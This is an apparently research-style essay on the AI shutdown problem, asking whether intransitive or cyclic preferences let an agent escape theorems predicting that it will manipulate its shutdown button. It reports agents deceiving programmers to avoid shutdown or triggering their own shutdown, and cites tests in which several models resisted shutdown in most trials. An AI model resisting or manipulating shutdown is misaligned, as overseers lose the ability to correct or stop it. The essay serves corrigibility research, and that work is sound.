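# Intransitive and cyclic preferences as a way around the shutdown theorems

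## The shutdown theorems and the conditions they rest on

The shutdown problem is the problem of building a capable artificial agent that people can reliably switch off. Several theorems show that an agent whose preferences meet a few simple conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. One of these conditions is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorems would not apply to an agent that broke this condition. Such an agent might leave its button alone, or it might merely become erratic and easy to exploit. A related question is whether the small inconsistencies that researchers find in real AI systems already weaken the incentive to interfere with shutdown.

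Whether intransitive preferences avoid the shutdown theorems depends on how the agent violates transitivity. Cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) do little to keep the agent from interfering with the shutdown button. Wherever the agent prefers staying on to shutting down, that preference alone gives it a reason to interfere, and a cycle elsewhere in its preferences does not remove that reason. A milder violation looks more useful. An agent could be indifferent between shutting down now and each of several ways of carrying on, while still ranking those ways against one another. Such an agent can lack the incentive to interfere, though it closely resembles an agent with incomplete preferences, which researchers have already proposed for other reasons. Scattered inconsistencies matter less, because each application of the theorems uses only a few preferences at a time.

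### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed the shutdown problem as a small version of the larger problem of building an agent that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. The button made the problem small enough to analyze mathematically, and they did not expect anyone to fit a literal one to a robot. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduced the task to three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use essentially the same three.

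The third requirement makes the problem hard, since an inert agent would meet the other two. The problem does not arise for every competent system. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has no information that people can switch it off and no way to stop them. The problem can arise with an agent that understands its situation and has tools to act on it, because the agent can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running.

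Theorems are useful here partly because nobody can predict which goals such an agent will end up with. A proof about every agent that meets certain conditions holds regardless of the agent's goals. It also shows that an agent can avoid the conclusion only by failing at least one of those conditions.

The 2015 model has three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function with two parts, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down after a press. In an example with invented numbers, normal work is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth c, and the programmers will press with probability 0.5. The agent can deceive them, which lowers the chance of a press to 0.1 but also lowers the value of its normal work to 9. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5c. Deception is worth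 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, or 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent prefers it whenever c is below 7.75. If the agent can instead raise the chance of a press to 0.9, with the same loss of value, it prefers to provoke a press whenever c is above 10.25. Between these two values it leaves the button alone, but the range narrows as manipulation takes less away from normal work. If manipulation takes nothing away, only c = 10 removes the incentive to manipulate.

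Even an agent that starts out perfectly balanced between staying on and being shut down gains a new reason to stay on if it comes into a windfall. Soares and colleagues examined a repair, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, that adds a correcting term to the utility function so that pressing the shutdown button and leaving it unpressed always have equal expected value. The repaired agent behaves as if it were certain that the button will not be pressed. If a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, the agent does best by building a small arm that presses its own button on tails, because its calculation counts only the cases where the button is not pressed, and those are now all heads. The paper ends by suggesting that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation altogether, but it offers no replacement.

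These results cover only expected utility maximisers. Such an agent assigns every option a number and prefers the option with the larger number. Because "larger than" is transitive, the agent's preferences are transitive by definition, and the model therefore cannot represent an intransitive agent. Thornley's theorems replace the single assumption of utility maximisation with separate conditions, so a reader can drop one and see what still follows.

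### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

Thornley states the theorems in a framework close to the one used in reinforcement learning. At each timestep, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, ending when the agent shuts down, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. Its probabilities reflect what the agent believes its actions will lead to, rightly or wrongly. Saying that an agent "believes" or "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it acts as if it does.

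An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and the other relations are defined in terms of this one. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, and "prefers" without qualification means this. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent between them. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has a preferential gap between them, and its preferences are incomplete. An agent lacks a preference between X and Y if it is indifferent or has a preferential gap between them.

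Thornley's companion essay, which has the same main title, *The Shutdown Problem*, gives everyday examples of indifference and preferential gaps. Someone offered a choice between two envelopes, each containing three dollar bills, will be indifferent, but if a fourth bill is added to one, they will prefer that one. Many people offered a choice between a career as an accountant at one salary and a career as a clown at another could not say which they prefer, and an extra dollar on the accountant's salary would not settle it. They have a preferential gap between the two careers, meaning that they prefer neither and a small improvement to one does not change that.

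The extra-dollar test reliably identifies indifference only when the agent's preferences are transitive. Without transitivity, an agent can weakly prefer X to Y and Y to X, which makes it indifferent by definition, and still not prefer a slightly improved Y to X.

Preferences turn into behaviour through one further assumption: an agent never chooses an action if it strictly prefers some other available action.

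The First Theorem applies in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state. The agent has three actions, and they differ only in the chance that someone presses the button at the next timestep:

- Prevent, which gives a chance f
- Leave, which gives a chance g
- Cause, which gives a chance h

Here f < g < h, and nothing else about the future depends on the choice. Let U be the lottery the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P the one it expects if the button is pressed. If f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, Prevent gives a 90% chance of U, Leave gives 50%, and Cause gives 10%. The set-up is artificial, since interfering with a button normally takes time and effort, but it isolates whether the agent will change the odds of a press when doing so takes neither.

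### The three theorems

According to the First Theorem, an agent that meets six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U.

The theorem relies mainly on a condition called Better Chances, under which an agent that prefers one thing to another also prefers a higher chance of getting the first rather than the other. The theorem does not imply this for an agent that lacks a preference between U and P, so an obvious idea is to build an agent that never has such a preference.

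*Second Theorem.* If an agent with complete and transitive preferences lacks a preference between X and Y, then it prefers anything better than X to Y and prefers Y to anything worse than X. The same holds with X and Y swapped.

Thornley illustrates the consequence with an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be useful, it must generally prefer more facts to fewer, at least among trajectories of the same length. Take six short trajectories, in which it discovers from 0 to 5 facts, and six long ones with the same range. Of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6, because it can lack a preference between each short trajectory and only one long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short or the long trajectory, and by the First Theorem it will act on that preference when it can. The share of pairs without a preference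 shrinks further if the agent distinguishes more grades of success. With 100 grades at each length, it can lack a preference in at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs.

Under the Third Theorem, an agent willing to give up something now for more later will also, in some cases, give up something now to prevent or cause a later press of the shutdown button. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up.

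Having to spend resources on interfering with the shutdown button may not deter the agent. Suppose the fact-finder is modestly patient, so that it would rather discover 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first, and that it places no value on an extra timestep without discoveries. Then it prefers discovering nothing at first and 101 facts later to discovering 50 facts and shutting down before the second timestep. It would therefore spend all the resources it could have used to discover those 50 facts on keeping the button unpressed. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal governance of AI agents, makes the general point that discrimination and patience, which make an agent useful, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

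The theorems share some of their conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | A preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available. | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | An agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z weakly prefers X to Z. | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next timestep and judges its present actions by that. | 1 |
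| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in its actions in shutdown-influencing states. | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between lotteries that the agent is indifferent between leaves it indifferent. | 1 |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance. | 1 |
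| Completeness | The agent has no preferential gaps. | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | The agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same success at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. | 3 |
| Patience | In the case at hand, the agent accepts a loss now for a large enough gain later, and refuses a gain now that costs too much later. | 3 |

Only Option Set Independence and Transitivity appear in all three rows of results, so an agent that violates either condition could in principle avoid every theorem.

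### Using the theorems to design agents

Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for engineers. To be sure that an agent will not manipulate its shutdown button, they must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, they need to find out whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would help to keep the agent shutdownable. The second question matters as much as the first, because an agent could violate a condition by having cyclic preferences about typefaces, for example, and still resist shutdown.

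Thornley finds no condition for which the answer to both questions is clearly yes. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one timestep ahead, and it is hard to see how it would be useful. Better Chances seems to be a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Armstrong's correcting term violates Option Set Independence but brings back the problems that Soares and colleagues found. Impatient agents would give up less to interfere, but they would also be less useful.

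The natural condition to give up is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Developers could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. But a capable agent could interfere in many ways, such as hiding its misbehaviour, arguing people out of pressing the button, building a decoy button or enlisting another agent. Training against each trick may produce narrow aversions that don't cover the next one. The aversion may also be too weak, holding in training but failing when the agent meets an opportunity large enough to outweigh it. Thornley prefers to give up Completeness, and the later proposal POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) does the same.

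Thornley discusses Transitivity in only one sentence, together with the condition about indifference-shifted lotteries. Perhaps developers could train useful agents that violate these conditions, Thornley writes, but "it's hard to see how these violations could keep agents shutdownable." Here Thornley is considering only the role of the two conditions in proving the First Theorem. After the Second and Third Theorems, Thornley returns to Completeness and Option Set Independence but not to Transitivity. Yet it is the Second Theorem that threatens an agent's lack of preference about shutdown, and a failure of transitivity might have a different effect there.

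### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorems describe the wrong moment, because the agent in a shutdown-influencing state is deciding what to do about a button when nobody has asked it to stop. Thorstad compares it to a dog that prefers to eat what is in its mouth but, once its owner says "drop it", prefers to drop it. A request could change an artificial agent's beliefs, since a human who urgently asks for shutdown has probably seen a danger, and an agent that cares about the danger may then prefer P to U. The First Theorem would still apply, but it would predict that this agent seeks shutdown. A request could also change the agent's preferences among trajectories. If the agent cares about respecting people's wishes, it prefers honouring a request to ignoring it even when everything afterwards is the same, which violates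 Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

Thornley could reply that both changes presuppose an agent that cares about the right things, whereas the shutdown button is there for cases where training has gone wrong. Thornley's companion essay gives three reasons to expect such cases: developers may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, an agent may learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. An agent with the wrong goal would treat a request to stop mainly as a warning that someone is about to press the button.

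Thorstad anticipates this reply and answers that it needs its own argument. A dog can be disobedient at times, "but he will not eat me." Similarly, an agent can fall short of full alignment without caring so little about people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

That answer has force against Thorstad's main target, the use of the theorems to support claims about existential catastrophe. It has less force against using the theorems to guide design, because a designer wants a shutdown button that works on agents that turn out badly, however rare they are. The experimental evidence that Thorstad reviews is mixed. In tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted a shutdown that interrupted their task in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.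 Stronger wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%, and Google DeepMind researchers found that clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the three models they tried. Requests did change what these models did, but none of the tests put the models in a position to do serious harm.

The dispute does not affect Transitivity. Thorstad restates the First Theorem's conditions, including Transitivity, and renames some of them. Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject Transitivity, but declines to challenge it and turns to button manipulation instead.

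## Three ways for preferences to be intransitive

Agents can violate Transitivity in several ways, because it is a condition on weak preference, which covers both strict preference and indifference. It therefore combines four narrower conditions. With P for strict preference and I for indifference, they are:

- PP: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers X to Z.
- II: an agent that is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z is indifferent between X and Z.
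- PI: an agent that prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z prefers X to Z.
- IP: an agent that is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Y to Z prefers X to Z.

Transitivity implies all four conditions. To derive PI, suppose that an agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z. It weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so by Transitivity it weakly prefers X to Z. If it also weakly preferred Z to X, then by Transitivity it would weakly prefer Y to X, which contradicts its strict preference for X over Y. So it strictly prefers X to Z. The extra-dollar test for indifference relies on PI. Similar arguments give the other three conditions. Conversely, an agent that meets all four conditions has transitive preferences, because every weak preference is either a strict preference or an indifference.

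Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sorts violations of transitivity by their pattern. If an agent has no preferential gaps, only three patterns are possible among three options:

| Failure | Pattern | PP | II | PI | IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cycle | A over B, B over C, C over A | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Broken chain | A over B, B over C, indifferent between A and C | fails | holds | fails | fails |
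| Intransitive indifference | A over B, indifferent between C and each of them | holds | fails | fails | fails |

A strict cycle satisfies II, PI and IP trivially, because it contains no indifference. A broken chain can also have a preferential gap between A and C, in which case it violates only PP.

The strict cycle breaks the fewest conditions, but it is the most severe failure. The agent prefers some other option to each option in the cycle, so no option is best. In a broken chain, the agent prefers nothing to A, and under intransitive indifference it prefers nothing to A or to C. PP rules out strict cycles of any length, because it requires an agent with a chain of strict preferences to prefer the first option to the last.

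### Strict cycles

Gustafsson gives the example of someone choosing between cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. They cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when two cups taste the same they prefer the one with less sugar, to limit their intake. They can taste a difference of two lumps, in which case they prefer the sweeter cup. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

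In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Tversky (1969) described an employer choosing between job applicants. The employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the applicant with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer picks the one with more experience. Suppose applicant A scores 120 and has six years of experience, B scores 123 and has four, and C scores 126 and has two. The employer prefers A to B and B to C on experience, but C to A on intelligence.

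Longer cycles can arise in the same way. Tversky imagines a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089 and agrees to one accessory after another because each adds little to the price. When the total reaches $2,593, the buyer may be unwilling to pay $504 for the whole set and so prefer the basic car.

These people compare options one attribute at a time. If they gave each option a single score, as a utility maximiser does, they could not have a cycle. Tversky analysed a general form of this comparison, in which the agent takes the difference between two options on each attribute, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. He proved that with three or more attributes, the agent's preferences are transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the underlying difference. So an agent that gives small differences less than proportional weight will have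 intransitive preferences among some of the possible options.

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three committee members rank three proposals, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives a strict cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. An artificial agent that chose by majority vote among several internal objectives could have cyclic preferences for the same reason.

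### Broken chains and intransitive indifference

Adding a fourth member to this committee can turn the cycle into a broken chain. If the new member ranks the proposals ABC, the committee prefers A to B and B to C, each by three votes to one, but splits evenly between A and C. If the committee treats a tie as indifference, its preferences violate PP but contain no cycle.

Intransitive indifference can arise when an agent cannot detect small differences. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, noted that theories of preference usually take indifference to be transitive, which requires people to discriminate perfectly between levels of utility. In his best-known example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. They have 401 cups, with the sugar increasing from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. They cannot taste the difference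 between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between them. If II held, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

Luce called this kind of structure a semiorder. Each option has a value, and the agent prefers X to Y only if X's value exceeds Y's by more than a fixed threshold. If the coffee drinker notices only differences of more than half a cube, they are indifferent between 1 cube and 1.4, and between 1.4 and 1.8, but prefer 1 cube to 1.8. Strict preference is still transitive, because two differences that each exceed the threshold add up to one that also exceeds it.

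The way an agent breaks ties can turn intransitive indifference into a strict cycle. If Gustafsson's coffee drinker cared only about taste, they would be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but would prefer three to one. Because they also prefer less sugar when they cannot taste a difference, they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

Some cases of intransitive indifference cannot come from a threshold. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers a free trip to Boston over a Boston trip that costs $1, but is indifferent between each of these and a free trip to Austin. This person might also prefer the $1 trip to a Boston trip that costs $2, yet be indifferent between the $2 trip and Austin. With a single threshold, the free Boston trip would then have to be more than two thresholds better than the $2 trip, and no value for Austin could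 lie within one threshold of both.

This matters for shutdown because an agent has the same pattern if it is indifferent between shutting down and each of three strictly ranked ways of carrying on. A developer could not produce this pattern merely by making the agent insensitive to small differences. Gustafsson points out that this kind of indifference survives small improvements and losses, as a preferential gap does.

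### Menus, changing preferences and error

One reason people can appear to have intransitive preferences is that their preferences depend on which options are available. A guest who politely avoids the largest slice of cake will prefer a medium slice to a small one when there is also a large one, but will take the small slice when the only other one is medium. The guest violates Option Set Independence, but their ranking of the slices within any one set of options can still be transitive.

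Menu dependence can look like a cycle when someone chooses between two options at a time. In a case Gustafsson discusses, a person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering. But staying at home out of cowardice is a different option from staying at home when the alternative is Rome, so the preferences contain no cycle. Such redescriptions need a limit, or they could explain away every cycle. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. On this view, a rational person may care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that some other option was available.

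Preferences that change over time can also look cyclic. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic adviser whose student offers her a choice between two of three meeting places three times a week. She always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. From nearest to farthest, the places rank ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays, the same three rankings that the committee members have. Her preferences are transitive on each day, but over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

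Finally, an agent with transitive preferences can produce a cycle by mistake. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but has an independent 10% chance of making the wrong choice in each comparison. If it compares each pair once, its choices will form a cycle 9% of the time. An agent that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. One cycle is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences, so researchers have to repeat the comparisons.

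### Are people's preferences intransitive?

In the best-known experiment on the question, Tversky used five gambles, here labelled a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing distant ones.

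He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. To allow for occasional slips, he counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By that measure, six of the eight had intransitive preferences, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One participant chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. When he interviewed the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

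Regenwetter and colleagues object that this measure treats a person's choices like the votes of a committee. Someone who moves between several transitive rankings, as the adviser does, can have a cycle in their majority choices. They therefore tested whether a mixture of transitive rankings could have produced each participant's choices. Whenever a person's current ranking puts X above Y and Y above Z, it also puts X above Z. The probabilities of their choices must therefore satisfy:

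P(X over Z) ≥ P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − 1

The participant who chose a over e 15% of the time also chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time. A mixture of transitive rankings would give a over e at least 30% of the time, but with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for a violation of this size. Six of the eight participants violated at least one such inequality, but only one violation was statistically significant. When Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, only 2 of the 54 data sets showed a significant violation, and both came from the same student.

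These results show that transitive preferences can explain most of the data, but intransitive preferences may explain them too. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) point out in *Violations of transitive preference* that, for five of the six participants whose choices looked intransitive, earlier analyses had found that a transitive and an intransitive model both fitted well. They then analysed Tversky's data together with data from four later experiments that used the same gambles. An intransitive model fitted best for two-thirds of the participants about whom their models made predictions.

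Response times can help separate intransitive preferences from error. People usually decide more slowly, and make more mistakes, when they are close to indifferent, so if most cycles came from error, they should contain at least one slow choice. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) examined two existing data sets and found that 54% of the apparent cycles in one and 90% in the other consisted entirely of choices faster than the participant's median. Using a stricter method, which also allows for people who move between transitive rankings, the paper concluded that a substantial share of the violations of transitivity were genuine. This conclusion depends on response times being a reliable sign of how strongly people prefer one option to another, and the paper cites a large body of psychological research to support that assumption.

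The way researchers display the options also matters. In the experiments in *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026), some participants violated transitivity even by the statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Participants were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole. That fits Tversky's theorem, which attributes intransitivity to comparing options attribute by attribute. Some people probably do have cyclic preferences, but experiments on transitivity are a poor guide to how common these are, because researchers often chose the gambles, and in the original study also the participants, to elicit cycles.

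### Can cyclic preferences be reasonable?

Whether cyclic preferences are rational matters for shutdown mainly because a capable agent might correct preferences it came to see as mistaken. Some philosophers hold that cyclic preferences are not always a mistake. Warren Quinn imagined a "self-torturer" who wears a device that delivers an electric current. Each increase in the current is too small to feel and earns the wearer $10,000, but the wearer can never turn the current down. At every setting the wearer prefers to go one step higher, yet prefers the lowest setting to the highest, where all the money doesn't make up for the agony.

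Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels defend similar cycles in what is better or worse. A year of intense pain seems better than many years of slightly milder pain, which seems better than a far longer period of pain that is milder still. Enough such steps lead to a mild ache that lasts for an enormous time, yet that ache seems better than the year of intense pain. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases, because utility can depend non-linearly on the differences between options.

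The standard reply is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent with cyclic preferences ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson also suggests how people can distinguish options that seem identical side by side. If coffee with one lump of sugar tastes different from coffee with three, but coffee with two lumps does not, a person can tell one lump from two by comparing each with three. The self-torturer could tell neighbouring settings apart in the same way, although this does not settle how much the difference should matter.

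Tversky doubted that the people in his experiment were irrational. He argued that comparing complicated options in full takes effort, and that a shortcut that ignores small differences may come close to a person's true preferences in most situations. People who rely on such a shortcut assume that nobody has arranged their options to exploit it, as Tversky had with his gambles.

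## Where the proofs use transitivity

All three shutdown theorems assume Transitivity, but each proof uses only some of the four narrower conditions that make it up. The proof of the First Theorem uses only PI and IP, and only to show that an agent does not care whether an outcome came about through interference with the button. The proof of the Second Theorem also uses only these two. PP, the condition that strict cycles violate, is used only in the Third Theorem, where it affects how much an agent would give up to interfere.

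### The First Theorem step by step

Because a trajectory includes the agent's actions, staying on after choosing Prevent is a different trajectory from staying on after choosing Leave, even if everything else is the same. Thornley therefore gives Prevent, Leave and Cause each their own pair of lotteries. U(Prevent) is what the agent expects if it chooses Prevent and the button stays unpressed, and P(Prevent) is what it expects if someone presses the button anyway. By Backward Induction, the agent treats Prevent as a gamble with a chance f of P(Prevent) and a chance 1 − f of U(Prevent).

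It helps to have a word for lotteries that differ only in which button action the agent took, such as U(Prevent) and U(Leave). Call them twins. Now suppose that the agent prefers U(Prevent) to P(Prevent). The proof that it chooses Prevent over Leave has four steps:

1. The agent is indifferent between twins. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes it indifferent between each trajectory in one lottery and the matching trajectory in the other. The condition about indifference-shifted lotteries extends this to the lotteries themselves.
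2. The agent prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave). It prefers U(Prevent) to P(Prevent) and is indifferent between P(Prevent) and P(Leave), so by PI it prefers U(Prevent) to P(Leave). It is also indifferent between U(Leave) and U(Prevent), so by IP it prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave).
3. By Better Chances, the agent prefers a gamble with a chance f of P(Leave), and U(Leave) otherwise, to the same gamble with the higher chance g. The gamble with chance g is simply the action Leave.
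4. The gamble with chance f in step 3 is a twin of Prevent, so the agent is indifferent between the two. By IP, it prefers Prevent to Leave.

Similar steps show that the agent prefers Prevent to Cause, and that an agent with the opposite preference chooses Cause.

The gamble in step 3 is what Leave would have been if people had been less likely to press the button, and it is not an action the agent can take. If f is 0.1, the agent would have a 90% chance of staying on and a 10% chance of shutting down, without touching the button. We can call this the clean gamble.

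Each time the proof applies PI or IP, it combines a strict preference with an indifference between twins. It never uses PP. It uses II only to show that an agent indifferent between U and P for one action is indifferent between them for every action. The theorem does not depend on this result, because it concerns only agents that prefer U or prefer P. If the agent prefers U(Leave) to P(Leave) from the start, step 2 is also unnecessary, and the comparison between Prevent and Leave depends on a single use of IP.

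Step 4 would also use Transitivity if Thornley's condition about indifference-shifted lotteries were narrower. Prevent differs from the clean gamble in both of its parts, since U(Prevent) replaces U(Leave) and P(Prevent) replaces P(Leave). Thornley's condition allows both replacements at once. A version that allowed only one at a time would need II to link them.

### The same result without transitivity

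If PI and IP only connect twins, they should become unnecessary when outcomes are described without the button action. The argument in this subsection is derived here from the definitions in Thornley's paper and does not appear in the paper itself.

Let U be what the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P what it expects if someone presses it, with no record of what the agent did to the button. For the fact-finder, the description might include only the number of facts discovered at each timestep and the time of shutdown. The three actions are then three gambles between the same two lotteries:

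- Prevent gives U with chance 1 − f and P with chance f.
- Leave gives U with chance 1 − g and P with chance g.
- Cause gives U with chance 1 − h and P with chance h.

Prevent gives the highest chance of U because f < g < h. An agent that prefers U to P therefore prefers Prevent to Leave, by Better Chances. It also prefers Prevent to Cause, by a separate application of the same condition, so it chooses Prevent. If it prefers P to U, it chooses Cause by the same argument.

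The argument does not need Transitivity, because it compares two actions at a time and never links the comparisons. Nor does it need the condition about indifference-shifted lotteries. It does need Backward Induction, so that the agent sees its actions as these gambles, and Option Set Independence, so that a preference between two actions still holds when a third is available. Violating both Transitivity and the lottery condition therefore does not help for an agent that compares outcomes without regard to the button action, which confirms Thornley's doubts about them.

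Leaving the action out of the description of outcomes assumes that twins compare in the same way with everything else. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation requires only that the agent be indifferent between twins when it compares them with each other. If the agent is transitive, the assumption follows from this indifference. An intransitive agent can be indifferent between twins and still violate the assumption, and only in that case could a failure of Transitivity block the First Theorem.

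### A check with SSB utility

This argument would have little interest if only transitive agents could satisfy Better Chances. Skew-symmetric bilinear utility, or SSB utility, shows that intransitive agents can satisfy it too. Peter Fishburn introduced this generalisation of expected utility in 1982. Expected utility theory gives each lottery a score of its own, whereas SSB utility gives a score φ(X, Y) to each pair of lotteries. The score is positive if the agent prefers X to Y, negative if it prefers Y to X, and zero if it is indifferent. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, state the two properties that give the theory its name:

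- Skew-symmetry: φ(X, Y) = −φ(Y, X). It follows that φ(X, X) = 0.
- Bilinearity: φ is linear in each of its two arguments. For example, the score of a coin toss between X and Z against Y is the average of φ(X, Y) and φ(Z, Y).

Given skew-symmetry, linearity in one argument implies linearity in the other, as *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) points out. The scores for pairs of certain outcomes then fix the scores for all lotteries:

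φ(X, Y) = Σ X(a) Y(b) φ(a, b)

Here X(a) is the chance of outcome a under X, Y(b) is the chance of outcome b under Y, and the sum covers every pair of outcomes. The sum is the average score of a pair formed by drawing one outcome independently from each lottery.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(X, Y) = u(X) − u(Y) for some ordinary utility function u. Preferences are transitive in this case but need not be in general. *SSB utility theory* (1984) drops the transitivity and independence axioms of expected utility and allows preference cycles.

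Brandl and Brandt discuss a simple kind of SSB agent, which prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome. Such an agent can rank certain outcomes consistently and still have cyclic preferences among lotteries, a result known as the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. Suppose that a fact-finding agent of this kind has three research plans, each with three equally likely results:

- Plan A yields 2, 4 or 9 facts.
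- Plan B yields 1, 6 or 8 facts.
- Plan C yields 3, 5 or 7 facts.

If each plan's result is independent of the others, A yields more facts than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B yields more than C in five, and C yields more than A in five. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, with a score of 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9 each time. All three plans yield 5 facts on average, so an agent that maximised the expected number of facts would be indifferent among them.

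To see how an SSB agent treats its shutdown button, take two gambles between U and P, one with a chance p of U and the other with a chance q. The following calculation, like the application to shutdown, is original working. By bilinearity:

φ(pU + (1 − p)P, qU + (1 − q)P)
= pq φ(U, U) + p(1 − q) φ(U, P) + (1 − p)q φ(P, U) + (1 − p)(1 − q) φ(P, P)

By skew-symmetry, φ(U, U) and φ(P, P) are zero and φ(P, U) is −φ(U, P). The expression therefore reduces to:

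[p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q] φ(U, P) = (p − q) φ(U, P)

If p is greater than q, this score is positive exactly when φ(U, P) is positive. So the agent prefers the higher chance of U exactly when it prefers U to P, as Better Chances requires. This holds for every SSB agent, even one with cyclic preferences.

Suppose the fact-finder with cyclic preferences will carry out plan A if no one presses the button and will discover nothing if someone does. Plan A always yields more than zero facts, so φ(U, P) = 1. If f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9, Prevent scores 0.4 against Leave and 0.8 against Cause, and the agent chooses Prevent. Replacing plan A with B or C gives the same scores.

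This agent also violates the condition about indifference-shifted lotteries. It is indifferent between plan A and a lottery that selects one of the three plans at random, but it prefers a coin toss between A and B to a coin toss between that lottery and B, with a score of 1/36. It therefore violates two of the First Theorem's conditions and still interferes. Such agents can also be implemented. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, by Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, gives an algorithm that computes an SSB agent's best policy in a Markov decision process (the standard model of reinforcement learning) with a finite number of steps.

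Some intransitive agents violate Better Chances. Brandl and Brandt give an example that applies easily to shutdown. The agent prefers one gamble to another only if the first gives more than a 2/3 chance of U and the second gives less than a 1/3 chance. It prefers U to P, since the first gives U for certain and the second gives no chance of it. But if Prevent gives a 90% chance of U and Leave gives 50%, it has no preference between them, so it might leave the button alone.

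Such an agent would be poorly designed. If people are 80% likely to press the button, Leave gives only a 20% chance of U, and the agent prefers Prevent. So it would reliably interfere exactly when people are likely to want it off. If it treated its ordinary work the same way, it would also have no preference between a plan with a 90% chance of success and one with a 50% chance.

### What would block the original proof

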